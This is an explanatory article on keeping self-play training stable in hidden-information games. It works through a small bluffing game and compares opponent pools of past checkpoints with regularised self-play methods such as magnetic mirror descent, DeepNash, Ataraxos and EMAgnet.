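# Maintaining diverse checkpoint pools in self-play training for games with hidden information

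## Self-play, hidden information and strategy collapse

Self-play trains a game-playing program by having it play against copies or earlier versions of itself. The program can start from random moves and needs no record of human games. Researchers have used self-play to reach superhuman strength in backgammon, Go, chess and poker. A known weakness in games with hidden information, such as cards in hand, is that the program may keep beating its most recent version while losing to strategies it once handled easily. One remedy is to save past versions and keep training against them, which means deciding which versions to save, which to play next, and how to tell whether the remedy worked.

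### Basic terms

A policy is a rule that maps what a player has observed so far to a probability for each available action. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) describes OpenAI Five, a program that plays the team video game Dota 2 using a policy that is a neural network with about 159 million parameters. Saving the parameters at one moment in training gives a checkpoint, a copy of the policy that stays fixed as training continues. An opponent pool is a stored set of policies, usually checkpoints, from which training opponents are drawn.

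Hidden information means facts that one player knows and another does not. Game theorists use the broader term imperfect information. According to Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024) in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, a game has perfect information only if players move one at a time. Rock-paper-scissors is therefore a game of imperfect information, even though it has no hidden cards. A player's information state is everything that player has seen and done so far. If two situations look identical to a player, they share an information state, and the policy must give the same action probabilities in both.

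A best response is the strategy that earns the most against a fixed opponent or a fixed mixture of opponents. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one side's winnings are the other side's losses, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy and takes both seats equally often cannot lose on average to any opponent. Schmid (2021), in *Search in Imperfect Information Games*, warns that this guarantee does not hold with three or more players.

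Exploitability measures how far a pair of policies falls short of that guarantee. Write J(π₁, π₂) for player 1's average winnings when the players use policies π₁ and π₂. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, define exploitability as

½ × [max J(π₁′, π₂) − min J(π₁, π₂′)],

where the maximum runs over everything player 1 could do against π₂, and the minimum over everything player 2 could do against π₁. This is what a worst-case opponent wins on average when it spends half its time in each seat. It is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium. (In large games researchers often have to estimate it.)

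### A small bluffing game

Two players, a bettor and a caller, each put a 1-chip ante in the pot. The bettor draws a card that is equally likely to be strong or weak, and only the bettor sees it. The bettor always bets 1 more chip with a strong card, and with a weak card either bluffs by making the same bet or gives up the ante. If the bettor bets, the caller can fold and lose the ante, or call by adding 1 chip. After a call, the bettor wins the pot if the card is strong, and the caller wins it if the card is weak.

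The bettor's average winnings per hand, for the four combinations of fixed habits, are:

| | Caller never calls | Caller always calls |
|---|---|---|
| Bettor never bluffs | 0 | 1/2 |
| Bettor always bluffs | 1 | 0 |

No cell is stable, since in each of them one player would do better by switching. The equilibrium therefore has to involve randomising, with probabilities that make each player's two choices equally good. Ferguson and Ferguson call this the indifference principle in *The Endgame in Poker*.

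A bettor with a weak card loses 1 by giving up. If the caller calls a fraction c of bets, a bluff wins 1 when the caller folds and loses 2 when the caller calls, for an average of (1 − c) − 2c = 1 − 3c. This equals −1, the same as giving up, when c = 2/3. If the caller calls more often than this, bluffing is a mistake; if less often, the bettor should bluff with every weak card.

The caller sees a bet and has to guess whether the bettor has a strong card or is bluffing. Folding loses 1. If the bettor bluffs with a fraction b of weak cards, the ratio of strong cards to bluffs among the bets is 1 to b. Calling loses 2 to a strong card and wins 2 from a bluff, so it earns (2b − 2)/(1 + b) on average. This equals −1 when b = 1/3. At that rate, three in four bets are made with a strong card, and the caller loses 1 on average whether they call or fold, even if they know how often the bettor bluffs.

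So the bettor bluffs with a third of weak hands, and the caller calls two thirds of bets. A strong card then earns 2 with probability 2/3 and 1 otherwise, which averages 5/3. A weak card averages −1 whether the bettor bluffs or folds. The two cards are equally likely, so the game is worth 1/3 of a chip per hand to the bettor. *Stripped-down poker*, a tutorial for the Gambit game-theory software package, solves the same game by computer and gets the same numbers. Its version also lets the bettor fold the strong card, which the bettor never does at equilibrium.

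If the bettor bluffs at rate b and the caller calls at rate c, the bettor wins an average of c/2 + b(1 − 3c/2) per hand. At the equilibrium bluffing rate, b = 1/3, the bettor earns 1/3 whatever the caller does. At the equilibrium calling rate, c = 2/3, the bettor also earns 1/3, however often they bluff. Equilibrium play in this game is therefore safe, but it gains nothing from the opponent's mistakes.

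### The best-response cycle

Suppose the players learn the game instead of solving it, taking turns to switch to the best response to the other's current strategy. If the caller starts by never calling, the bettor's best response is to always bluff, which wins 1 chip a hand. The caller should then always call, which reduces the bettor's winnings to 0. The bettor should then never bluff, which wins 1/2 chip a hand. The caller's best response to that is to never call, which returns the players to where they started.

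Each step improves results against the current opponent, but the full loop makes no overall progress. Exploitability is 1/2 at two of the loop's four strategies and 1/4 at the other two, while at equilibrium it would be zero.

The equilibrium is hard to reach because the formula above is linear in b, so the bettor's best bluffing rate is either 0 or 1 unless c is exactly 2/3. Against a caller who calls 60% of bets, slightly below 2/3, the best response is to bluff every time. Schmid proves that some deterministic strategy is always among the best responses, so a learner that jumps to such a response at each step will never settle on a bluffing rate of one third. Smaller steps don't reliably fix this. Policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities a little at a time, can represent a rate of one third, but Rudolph and colleagues note that the learning dynamics of these methods in self-play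 generally cycle, diverge or become chaotic.

Averaging over the cycle doesn't remove the errors either. A pair of players who spend equal time at each stop bluff half the time and call half the time, which still has an exploitability of 1/8. Schmid makes the same point with a different two-by-two game, and adds that rock-paper-scissors is misleading here because its cycle happens to visit the three moves in the equilibrium proportions. Averaging does work when players respond to the average of past play at every step.

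### Why chess needs no bluffing rate

The bettor cannot work out how often to bluff from the weak card alone, because the value of a bluff, 1 − 3c, depends on what the caller does without seeing that card. The caller acts on a belief about the card, and the accuracy of that belief depends on how often the bettor bluffs. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018) says more generally that the best choice depends on both the player's beliefs about the hidden state and how everyone else will play from then on. Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues (2020) point out in *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* that the value of an action may therefore depend on the probability of choosing it. For example, once opponents have adjusted, a bluff is worth more to a player who rarely bluffs.

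In chess, both players see the whole position. In principle, one can work backwards from the end of the game and give each position a single value that does not depend on how often a player enters it. The player then picks a move that leads to the best value. Randomizing the choice gains nothing, since the opponent sees the move before replying. Some deterministic policy is therefore optimal.

Turning the card face up in the bluffing game has the same effect. The caller folds to every strong card and calls every bluff, so the bettor stops bluffing, and the bettor's expected winnings fall from a third of a chip to 0.

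Hidden information does not always require randomising, though. Ferguson and Ferguson's general solution shows that with these stakes, if the strong card came at least three-quarters of the time, the bettor should always bet and the caller should always fold. Even when a game has a deterministic equilibrium, self-play may not find it. Schmid adds a fourth move to rock-paper-scissors, water, which draws against everything. Both players choosing water is an equilibrium, but best-response self-play can cycle through rock, paper and scissors forever without finding it.

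### Non-transitive play

Play is transitive if A beats C whenever A beats B and B beats C, and non-transitive if C beats A instead. Three policies in the bluffing game form such a non-transitive cycle. When each policy plays both seats in turn, "never bluff, never call" beats "never bluff, always call", which beats "always bluff, always call", which beats "never bluff, never call", each by an average of 1/4 of a chip per hand. None of the three is best, so a rating that ranked them would be meaningless.

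Ordinary self-play assumes that a version which beats its predecessor also beats all the earlier ones, as Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) note in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*. They observe that cycles often arise in games with simultaneous moves or imperfect information. They also prove that every game in a broad class of two-player zero-sum games splits into a transitive part and a cyclic part, and they say that few games are purely one or the other. Even in poker, a program can make many straightforward improvements, such as learning not to fold the best possible hand, and self-play teaches these well.

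### Strategy collapse and entropy collapse

Strategy collapse is the narrowing of play during self-play training, so that a policy beats its recent self but loses to strategies it once handled. OpenAI (2018) introduced the term in this sense when announcing OpenAI Five, and Berner and colleagues later defined it as when "the agent forgets how to play against a wide variety of opponents". They explain that a narrow set of strategies is enough to defeat the immediately preceding version. To guard against this, they played a fifth of all training games against past versions.

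*PillagerBench* (2025) is a benchmark in which teams of language-model agents compete in Minecraft. One system, TactiCrafter, played an identical copy of itself for 20 episodes and was tested against a set of built-in opponents after every five. In a scenario where the opponent's strategy matters a great deal, TactiCrafter specialised against its copy and did worse against different opponents. In another, where the opponent hardly interferes, experience from self-play could improve its results. With three repetitions, this is more an illustration than a measurement, but the contrast is what we would expect if the problem is fitting to a single opponent.

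Entropy collapse is the loss of randomness within a single policy, until it chooses the same action almost every time at a given information state. Action entropy measures this randomness as −Σ p log p, summed over the actions available at that state. In base 2, a bettor who bluffs a third of the time with a weak card has an entropy of about 0.92 bits there, and one who always or never bluffs has zero.

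Most writing on entropy collapse concerns a single learner with no opponent. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a loop in which training reinforces winning actions and concentrates probability on them, so the policy tries fewer alternatives and has fewer chances to discover a better one. In one logged run of a search agent, entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps. Entropy should also fall when a policy has found the right answer, so *Long-MDR* (2026), on training research agents, diagnoses a collapse only when entropy keeps falling while reward has stopped rising.

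Losing randomness causes a further problem in games with hidden information, because the correct strategy may require it and an opponent that keeps learning can exploit its absence. *A Structural Threshold in Decision Capacity Governs Collapse in Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures this effect in Kuhn poker, a three-card game with a single round of betting. The experiment forced the first player to check every hand and fold to any bet. That player lost 0.228 chips per hand against a fixed equilibrium opponent and 0.926 against an opponent that kept adapting, close to the maximum loss of 1. Because the experiment imposed this total rigidity from outside, the figures show how much an adapting opponent can win from a predictable player, but not how often training produces one.

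Each kind of collapse can cause the other. If the bettor's policy loses its randomness and never bluffs, the caller's training games contain no bluffs. The caller then isn't penalized for folding to every bet, and it gradually loses what it had learned about when to call. Conversely, if the caller has narrowed to one habit, such as folding too much, the bettor's best response is a single action, in this case bluffing. Every update then pushes the bettor's bluffing rate towards 1 and its policy's entropy towards zero.

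Loss of randomness and forgetting can also occur separately. A betting policy whose bluffing rate swings between 10% and 90% keeps some randomness, but an opponent can still exploit it at either end of the swing. A chess program can become nearly deterministic and forget nothing. Keeping a policy random is therefore a separate task from keeping it in practice against old opponents. OpenAI Five's training did both, using games against past versions and an entropy bonus, which is a small reward for keeping the action probabilities spread out. Berner and colleagues found that a coefficient of 0.01 on the bonus worked best early in training, and that larger values did much worse because the actions became too random.

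## Why training against past opponents counters cycling

In the best-response cycle, each player answers only the other's latest strategy. In fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in a 1949 RAND Corporation report and published in 1951, each player instead best-responds to the average of everything the other has played so far. Robinson (1951) proved in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game* that these averages approach equilibrium in every finite two-player zero-sum game. Training against a pool of checkpoints approximates fictitious play and has the same main weakness, which is that the average of all the policies converges but the newest one may not.

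### Fictitious play on the bluffing game

Most accounts have both players update at once, but Brown had them take turns, as Berger (2007) notes in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play*. Robinson's proof covers both versions. Here the caller goes first in each round and never calls in the first round. After that, the caller calls every bet if the bettor's average bluffing rate is above 1/3 and folds to every bet if it is below. The bettor bluffs with every weak card if the caller's average calling rate, including the current round, is below 2/3 and never bluffs if it is above. If a player's two choices are tied, the player repeats their previous choice.

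| Round | Caller this round | Calling rate so far | Bettor this round | Bluffing rate so far | Exploitability of the averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | never calls | 0% | always bluffs | 100% | 0.500 |
| 2 | always calls | 50% | always bluffs | 100% | 0.250 |
| 3 | always calls | 67% | always bluffs | 100% | 0.167 |
| 4 | always calls | 75% | never bluffs | 75% | 0.125 |
| 10 | always calls | 90% | never bluffs | 30% | 0.075 |
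| 11 | never calls | 82% | never bluffs | 27% | 0.068 |
| 14 | never calls | 64% | always bluffs | 29% | 0.036 |
| 17 | always calls | 59% | always bluffs | 41% | 0.059 |
| 100 | always calls | 70% | never bluffs | 37% | 0.018 |
| 1,000 | never calls | 67.8% | never bluffs | 32.7% | 0.006 |

The players still cycle endlessly through the same four habits, but as the history grows, it takes more rounds to move its average past the point where the other player switches. Each stage of the cycle therefore lasts longer but makes up a smaller share of the history. The caller's first run of calling takes up 9 of the first 10 rounds. The run that ends in round 982 lasts 104 rounds, about a tenth of the total, so it shifts the average much less. Exploitability does not fall steadily (it rises between rounds 14 and 17), and UCLA's lecture notes *Approximating the Solution* show the same unevenness in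 a three-by-three game.

Robinson's proof works by induction on the size of the game. If every strategy was a best response at some point in a long stretch of rounds, none can have fallen far behind the others, and the total that the players could still gain by switching depends on the length of the stretch, not of the whole history. If some strategy was never a best response during the stretch, the players were in effect playing a smaller game, for which the result already holds. In both cases, the possible gain per round goes to zero. The averages can fail to settle when payoffs are not zero-sum, as in a three-by-three game by Lloyd Shapley that Berger cites.

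The theorem guarantees very little about the speed of convergence. Between rounds 100 and 1,000 of the bluffing game, exploitability falls by a factor of about three, roughly as it would if the error after t rounds were proportional to 1/√t. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that fictitious play achieves this rate in every zero-sum game. *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* (2014) refuted the version in which an adversary may choose how to break ties. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) then presented a ten-by-ten game with no ties after the first step, in which the error shrinks only as t^(−1/3).

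Fictitious play can converge arbitrarily slowly, depending on the game. In *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026) constructed, for every whole number k from 2 upwards, a game with (k+1)² − 5 actions per player where the error after t rounds shrinks as t^(−1/k). When k is 8, each player has 76 actions, and halving the error takes about 256 times as many rounds. Although they designed these games to be slow, and experiments had long suggested that Karlin's rate was typical, nobody can name a number of checkpoints that is enough for every game.

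### The pool as a mixed strategy

Suppose a pool holds the caller's versions from the first ten rounds, and the training program picks one at random before each hand. Nine always call and one never does, so the bettor faces a call 90% of the time. This is exactly the caller's average over those rounds, so learning to beat the pool is the same as learning a best response to that average. Zhong, Zhou and Peng (2020), in *Efficient Competitive Self-Play Policy Optimization*, treat uniform sampling and the historical average as equivalent by definition. Zhang and colleagues report that recent methods often sample past policies instead of keeping separate memories, as earlier versions of fictitious self-play did.

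The learner doesn't need to start over each time the pool grows. In *Fictitious Self-Play in Extensive-Form Games*, Heinrich, Lanctot and Silver (2015) show that a best response to the pool's old average strategy is still nearly a best response to the new one. When a hundredth checkpoint is added with equal weight, the old response falls short of the best possible payoff by at most 1% of the game's payoff range. Convergence is also possible with imperfect best responses, provided that the errors vanish over time. The weights given to successive checkpoints must also shrink towards zero, but slowly enough that their sum is infinite.

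A pool that keeps only a few recent policies breaks the condition on weights, because each new policy always makes up a large share of the pool. Heinrich and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games*, simulated this effect by giving every new strategy the same fixed weight in the average. Exploitability fell at first and then levelled off.

Drawing one checkpoint and keeping it for the whole game amounts to playing a mixed strategy, which means choosing a complete plan at random before play starts. A behavioural strategy randomises at each information state. Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that a player who remembers everything they have seen and done can convert either kind into the other without changing how often any outcome occurs. The conversion takes more than a plain average of the action probabilities.

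A version of the bluffing game in which the bettor can make a second bet after a call shows why. With a weak card, policy A always makes both bets, while policy B makes the first bet 10% of the time and never makes the second. If the bettor picks one of the two policies at random and the caller always calls, half of all weak hands end in a double bluff. If the bettor instead averages the two policies' probabilities at each bet, it makes the first bluff 55% of the time and the second 50% of the time, so only 27.5% of weak hands end in a double bluff.

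The plain average goes wrong because B rarely gets as far as the second bet. Of the weak hands that do get there, 1/(1 + 0.1), or 91%, belong to A. The correct rate for the second bluff is therefore 91%, and 55% of 91% is the 50% we started with. In general, if the pool draws policy k with probability wₖ, the equivalent behavioural strategy plays action a at information state s with probability

Σ wₖ xₖ(s) πₖ(a | s) / Σ wₖ xₖ(s),

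where both sums run over the pool, and xₖ(s) is the product of the probabilities that policy k gives to the player's own earlier actions on the way to s. The cards and the opponent's moves drop out. The original bluffing game hides the whole issue, because each player acts at most once and so every policy reaches its decision equally often.

Heinrich and colleagues tested both kinds of averaging in Leduc hold'em, a poker game with six cards and two betting rounds. They ran each version five times for 400,000 iterations. Every run with weighted averaging came much closer to equilibrium than the runs with plain averaging, where exploitability stayed noisy. A program that draws one checkpoint and uses it for the whole game gets the correct weighting automatically, but one that blends the networks' outputs at each move does not.

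### The average and the latest policy

After 1,000 rounds of best responses in the bluffing game, the players' average policies have an exploitability of 0.006, though each policy in those averages is weak on its own. The latest pair, for example, is a bettor who never bluffs and a caller who never calls, and its exploitability is 0.5, the same as in round 1.

A policy can score well against stored opponents and still be very easy to beat. After round 2, for example, the pool contains one never-caller and one always-caller. Always bluffing earns 0.5 chips per hand against this pool, well above the equilibrium value of 1/3, but a caller who adapts will call every bet and cut those winnings to 0. Bluffing a third of the time earns only 1/3 against the pool, but it would still earn 1/3 after the caller adapted.

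A player with the right long-run frequencies can still be exploited if the opponent can predict the order of play, so moves must be drawn at random in a way the opponent can't foresee. In an exercise from UCLA's notes, two players each choose one of two options at the same time. If the choices match, the first player wins √2 or 1, depending on the option, and otherwise wins nothing. The game is worth about 0.59 per round to that player. But if the first player always best-responds to the opponent's average past play, an opponent who knows this can avoid a match in every later round. The first player then wins nothing in those rounds, even though their frequencies still converge to the equilibrium ones.

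One way to play the average strategy is to keep the pool after training. *Single Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Steinberger, 2019) did this for counterfactual regret minimisation, another family of algorithms in which the average strategy converges and the latest usually does not. *Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2018) had trained an extra network to approximate the average. Steinberger instead stored the network from every iteration and drew one at the start of each game, favouring later ones as that algorithm's average requires. He proved that this reproduces the average exactly if the stored networks are accurate, and that an opponent can't detect the method from the play. The networks were small enough that 25,000 of them would fit in 10 gigabytes. At four bytes per parameter, the same space would hold about 15 copies of OpenAI Five.

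### Neural fictitious self-play

Heinrich and Silver instead used a single network to represent an agent's average strategy. In their method, neural fictitious self-play, each agent has two networks. One learns by trial and error to best-respond to the other agents' play. The other learns to imitate the first network's behavior over the whole run, so its output approximates the agent's average strategy.

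Before each game, the agent chooses which network to use. In the poker experiments, it used the average network 90% of the time and the best-response network the other 10%. Only the best-response games add examples for the average network to imitate, since otherwise it would be copying itself. Reservoir sampling gives every example generated so far the same chance of still being in memory. Because the examples come from whole games, each information state appears as often as the past policies reached it, which supplies the weighting in the formula above.

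When Heinrich and Silver replaced the reservoir with a window of recent examples, learning in Leduc hold'em diverged. They also added an average network to DQN, a standard reinforcement-learning method, to record the agents' average strategy without influencing their training. The DQN agents kept training against each other's latest strategies, and neither those strategies nor the recorded average approached equilibrium. Heinrich and Silver think this happened because the agents' games were too similar and covered too narrow a range of states. Averaging over the best-response cycle also failed in the bluffing game. The average has to supply the opponents during training, because computing it afterwards does not fix the policies.

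A practical pool that skips the imitation network keeps that benefit, because its opponents still come from the average, but training no longer produces a single policy that represents the average. A developer who then deploys the latest checkpoint is using a policy that Robinson's theorem doesn't cover. The damage may be smaller than in the bluffing game, since a network that learns in small steps and keeps some randomness won't jump between extremes, but this isn't guaranteed.

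### Pools built from expanding models

In *Improving Fictitious Play Reinforcement Learning with Expanding Models*, Qin, Pang and Yu (2019) kept the old policies inside the final agent. They were concerned about forgetting, because training one network against a new opponent changes all its parameters, including those that handled earlier opponents. At each iteration, they froze the existing sub-models and trained a new one against the opponent pool. A selector network then chose which sub-model acted at each decision.

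They drew one sub-model per game, recorded which one was playing at each point, and trained the selector to predict it. The correct prediction at an information state depends on how often each sub-model reaches that state. A perfectly trained selector would therefore reproduce the weighted average exactly.

The results are mixed. In Kuhn poker, the expanding model improved faster than neural fictitious self-play at first but finished farther from equilibrium, 0.08 against 0.03, after half as many games. Runs varied enough that the final order is uncertain. In Mini-RTS, a small real-time strategy game, win rates against scripted opponents dropped notably during training for agents without expanding models, but little or not at all for agents with them. A variant of the expanding model won only 52% to 54% of games against three alternatives. The selector also becomes harder to train as sub-models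 accumulate, and Qin and colleagues stopped at ten in their larger games.

In a treasure-hunting game on a grid, they found that a uniform pool, with one policy drawn per game, was easier to exploit than the expanding model. They attribute this to the pool keeping the same policy throughout each game. That can't be the full explanation, because an accurate selector would score the same on average as the pool it imitates. Differences in how the policies were trained, or errors by the selector that happened to help, seem more likely.

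### What old opponents add to exploration

A pool also brings back situations that the latest opponent no longer creates, such as bluffs. If one checkpoint in a pool of ten always bluffs and the other nine never do, one bet in eleven is a bluff. Calling is correct only when at least one bet in four is a bluff, so the caller should still fold, but it keeps getting examples of what a call can win. Zhong and colleagues cite work on simulated sumo wrestling in which agents behaved more variedly and trained more steadily against random past opponents than against the latest one. In their own experiments, however, agents learned more slowly from random past opponents than from the hardest opponents in a group that trained together. Some games against old checkpoints teach a strong player very little, which is one reason to sample them unevenly.

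Training against old opponents brings back only the opponents' behavior in those situations. A player who folds to every bet never finds out which bets were bluffs, no matter who is betting. The learner also has to try actions it has neglected, so Heinrich and Silver's best-response networks chose a random action some of the time.

A pool is also limited to strategies that the run has already produced. Suppose the bettor could bet either 1 chip or 5, and the policy had dropped the larger bet before the first checkpoint. No stored bettor would make that bet, so the caller would get no practice against it. Exact fictitious play avoids this problem because it compares every available strategy in each round, and would add the 5-chip bet as soon as it became the best response. A reinforcement learner finds that bet only if it happens to try it often enough. Otherwise, someone has to train an exploiter,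 an opponent whose purpose is to find such gaps.

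## Deciding between a pool and regularised self-play

A pool counters cycling by changing the learner's opponents. In regularised self-play, the learner keeps playing its current self, but each update also pulls its policy towards a reference policy to damp the cycling. This method needs no stored opponents, and the latest policy can itself approach equilibrium, so there is no need to reconstruct an average policy after training. If the game is two-player and zero-sum and the aim is a policy that is hard to exploit, the evidence favours starting with regularised self-play and adding a pool if the learner forgets how to beat earlier strategies.

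### Reward plus a penalty for distance

*From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games* (2020) proved that a standard family of learning rules keeps returning close to its starting point in a class of games with hidden information. Changing the rewards made the same rules converge, though to a slightly shifted equilibrium. Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria*, then introduced magnetic mirror descent, which puts the correction into the policy update. At each information state, the new policy is the π that maximises

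Σ π(a) q(a) − α KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) KL(π, π_old).

q(a) is the average result of taking action a if both players otherwise keep to their current policies. KL(π, ρ) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ π(a) log[π(a)/ρ(a)], which is zero when the two policies match and grows as they become more different. The reference policy ρ is called the "magnet", and α sets how strongly the new policy is drawn towards it. The last term penalises distance from the previous policy, so a small step size η keeps the new policy close to the previous one.

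If the reference plays all n actions equally often, KL(π, ρ) equals log n minus the action entropy of π, so a pull towards uniform play is equivalent to an entropy bonus with coefficient α. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the most widely used policy-gradient method, has an optional entropy bonus and limits the size of each update in its own way. Rudolph and colleagues point out that PPO already contains a version of all three terms.

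In the bluffing game, the pull towards the reference makes the bettor's bluffing rate change gradually as the caller's behaviour changes, instead of switching suddenly between always and never. With α = 0.1 and a uniform reference, the bettor does best, after the penalty, by bluffing with 88% of weak cards against a caller who calls 60% of bets, and with 27% against one who calls 70%. The two players can now settle, but slightly off the true equilibrium. The bettor bluffs 37% of the time, the caller calls 68% of the time, and exploitability is 0.013. With α = 1, the rates are 55% and 60%, and exploitability is 0.086.

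### Why the pull and the step size shrink together

A smaller α brings the resting point closer to equilibrium but requires smaller steps, because the weaker pull provides less damping. Sokota and colleagues proved that magnetic mirror descent converges if the step size η is at most α/L², where L measures how strongly one player's action values respond to changes in the other's strategy. With α = 0, this bound allows no positive step size, and plain gradient steps, a closely related method, cycle or diverge however small the steps are.

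The bluffing game shows the same trade-off. Suppose both players update simultaneously, starting near the resting point. With α = 0.1, their strategies spiral inwards if η is below about 0.64 and outwards if it is above. With α = 0.05, the limit on η drops to about 0.31.

Starting with a tiny α would be slow. The proof guarantees that the remaining distance shrinks by a factor of at least 1 + αη per step. At the largest step the theorem allows, αη is α²/L², so halving α means roughly four times as many steps for the same progress. It is more practical to start with a large α and large steps, then reduce both during training. The proof does not cover neural networks, so their schedule has to be found by experiment.

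Another way to remove the bias is to keep pulling the policy towards a reference but update the reference during training. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) describes DeepNash, a program that uses this method to play Stratego, a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag. The method first changes the rewards to penalise each player for departing from the reference and reward it when the opponent does. It then trains until play settles, makes the settled policy the new reference, and repeats. In small games, the successive settled policies provably converge to an equilibrium of the original game.

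Perolat and colleagues criticised training against past versions for lacking theoretical foundations and being hard to tune. The first criticism is fair for pools whose users deploy the latest checkpoint, but not for an exact average of past play.

### Seven thousand runs with exact exploitability

Rudolph and colleagues suspected that poor tuning in earlier experiments had led many researchers to believe that ordinary policy-gradient methods fail in games with hidden information. They tested this on liar's dice and on four versions of tic-tac-toe and 3×3 Hex in which players cannot see each other's moves. Each game has between 6 million and 27 million information states, and the team wrote software to compute exact exploitability for every game.

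The team compared seven algorithms. Four were neural fictitious self-play; policy-space response oracles (PSRO), a double-oracle method in which each new policy is a best response to an equilibrium mixture of the stored ones; ESCHER, a regret-minimisation method; and the method behind DeepNash. The other three were policy-gradient methods: PPO, a variant called PPG, and magnetic mirror descent. The team ran each algorithm with 50 settings per game, using three random seeds per setting and 10 million steps per run. They then reran the best five settings with ten new seeds, bringing the total to 7,000 runs.

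None of the first four algorithms outperformed the three policy-gradient methods, which performed about equally well. Neural fictitious self-play and DeepNash's method came close in some games, while ESCHER was uncompetitive in every game. PSRO did well only in the ordinary version of hidden-move Hex, and only on some seeds. In that version, the first player has a deterministic winning strategy and so does not need to randomise.

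Slow convergence probably explains part of this. After 512 iterations in one version of hidden-move tic-tac-toe, fictitious play with exact best responses and no neural networks still had an exploitability of 0.29, while a regret-based solver reached 0.0004. A pool trained by reinforcement learning has to approximate each of those best responses, which takes much more computation. Giving PSRO up to 20 times as many games per response didn't help, and its better settings did worse in all four board games.

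The amount of entropy regularisation strongly affected results, and the best averages came with coefficients between 0.05 and 0.2. The defaults in seven popular libraries range from 0 to 0.01, so a developer whose PPO agent cycles under default settings should raise the entropy coefficient before building a pool.

The study is weaker evidence against pools than its size suggests. Four of the five games are similar, the team tested only the original PSRO and neural fictitious self-play, and preliminary runs suggested that every algorithm would keep improving past 10 million steps. Both methods learned their best responses with DQN, which favours a single action at each information state, so the experiment changed the learning method as well as the opponents. The team did not test PPO with a strong entropy bonus and a pool of checkpoints.

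Fan and Farina (2026) later extended the pool-free approach. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* shows that PPO's usual estimate of how good an action was includes noise from the random actions that follow it. In a single-agent task this noise fades as the policy becomes more certain, but in a game that requires randomising it persists. Fan and Farina averaged over the possible later actions instead, kept the regularisation towards uniform play, and cut exploitability by more than 15% compared with tuned baselines in three of the same games. Their agent also won 33 ± 19 thousandths of a big blind per hand over a million hands against Slumbot, a strong poker program.

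### Ataraxos

The most impressive result without a pool comes from Stratego. In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) trained a program called Ataraxos by self-play on games from its current policy or a very recent one. Its reference policy for moves picks a movable piece at random and then a random legal move for that piece, whereas choosing uniformly among all moves would favour pieces with many options.

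At training iteration t, the strength of the pull is 0.05/t^0.3, which falls to about 0.002 by the end of the run. The learning rate, which controls the size of updates, falls from 0.0001 to 0.000005. A further penalty keeps each new policy close to the one that generated the games. Sokota and colleagues call the whole scheme dynamically damped self-play.

They compare the regularisation to an energy reserve. When they reduced the regularisation too slowly, the program's play stayed underdeveloped. When they reduced it too fast, the program improved quickly at first, but its entropy collapsed, it had little capacity to learn afterwards, and it was often easy to exploit. A developer who judged schedules only by early gains would therefore choose one that reduces regularisation too fast.

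Ataraxos played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion and the most decorated Stratego player, and won 15, lost 1 and drew 4. Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt to him, and he earned a bonus for each win or draw, so he had the time and incentive to look for weaknesses. That makes the match a better test of exploitability than a series of one-off games, although one person can miss a weakness that a trained adversary would find.

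Ataraxos also searched ahead during these games, using a network that predicts the opponent's hidden pieces, so the score reflects search as well as self-play training. In Barrage Stratego, a variant with eight pieces a side, the policy without search won 50-game series against three of the four top-ranked players, including Niemeijer, whom it beat by 26 wins to 21 with 3 draws.

Sokota and colleagues also played 22 checkpoints from the main Stratego run against each other, with at least 2,000 games per pair. Later checkpoints generally beat earlier ones, so the forgetting that a pool is meant to prevent did not appear, at least when the program played its own earlier checkpoints. But none of the ablations added a pool, so we don't know whether one would have helped.

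Training cost less than $8,000, against an estimated $3 million or more for DeepNash. DeepNash had no pool either, so the saving is not an argument against pools. In 2022, DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games on the website Gravon and finished third in the site's rankings. Sokota and colleagues note that most strong players had left the site by then, and that DeepNash's opponents did not know they were facing a program with a fixed strategy. In demonstration games at the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 and lost 9.

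### EMAgnet: a running average as the reference

A uniform reference pulls the policy towards every action, including strictly dominated ones. An action is strictly dominated if some alternative does better whatever the opponent does. In a game with many such actions, a strong pull makes the policy play them too often. Once the pull is weak enough for the policy to stop playing them, it may be too weak to keep the policy mixing among the good actions.

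*EMAgnet* (Maidment, Lanier and colleagues, 2026) instead pulls the policy π towards a reference policy ρ, whose network weights are a running average of π's. After each update, the reference weights become (1 − τ) times their old value plus τ times the current weights of π. With τ = 0.0001, about half of the average comes from the last 6,900 updates. When the policy stops playing a bad action, the reference gradually stops playing it too. If the policy swings between good actions, the reference should keep some probability on each. The penalty is KL(ρ, π), the reverse of the order in magnetic mirror descent, and it grows without limit as the policy's probability of playing an action falls to zero while the reference still plays it.

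The reference policy is a compressed memory of past play that needs storage for one extra network, while a pool of 16 checkpoints needs storage for 16. The compression loses a lot, because averaging two networks' weights need not produce a policy that mixes their strategies, and no one can recover an individual old opponent from the average. The learner also never plays against the reference policy. The penalty for diverging from it applies only at information states that current self-play reaches, so it cannot bring back situations that the current policy no longer creates.

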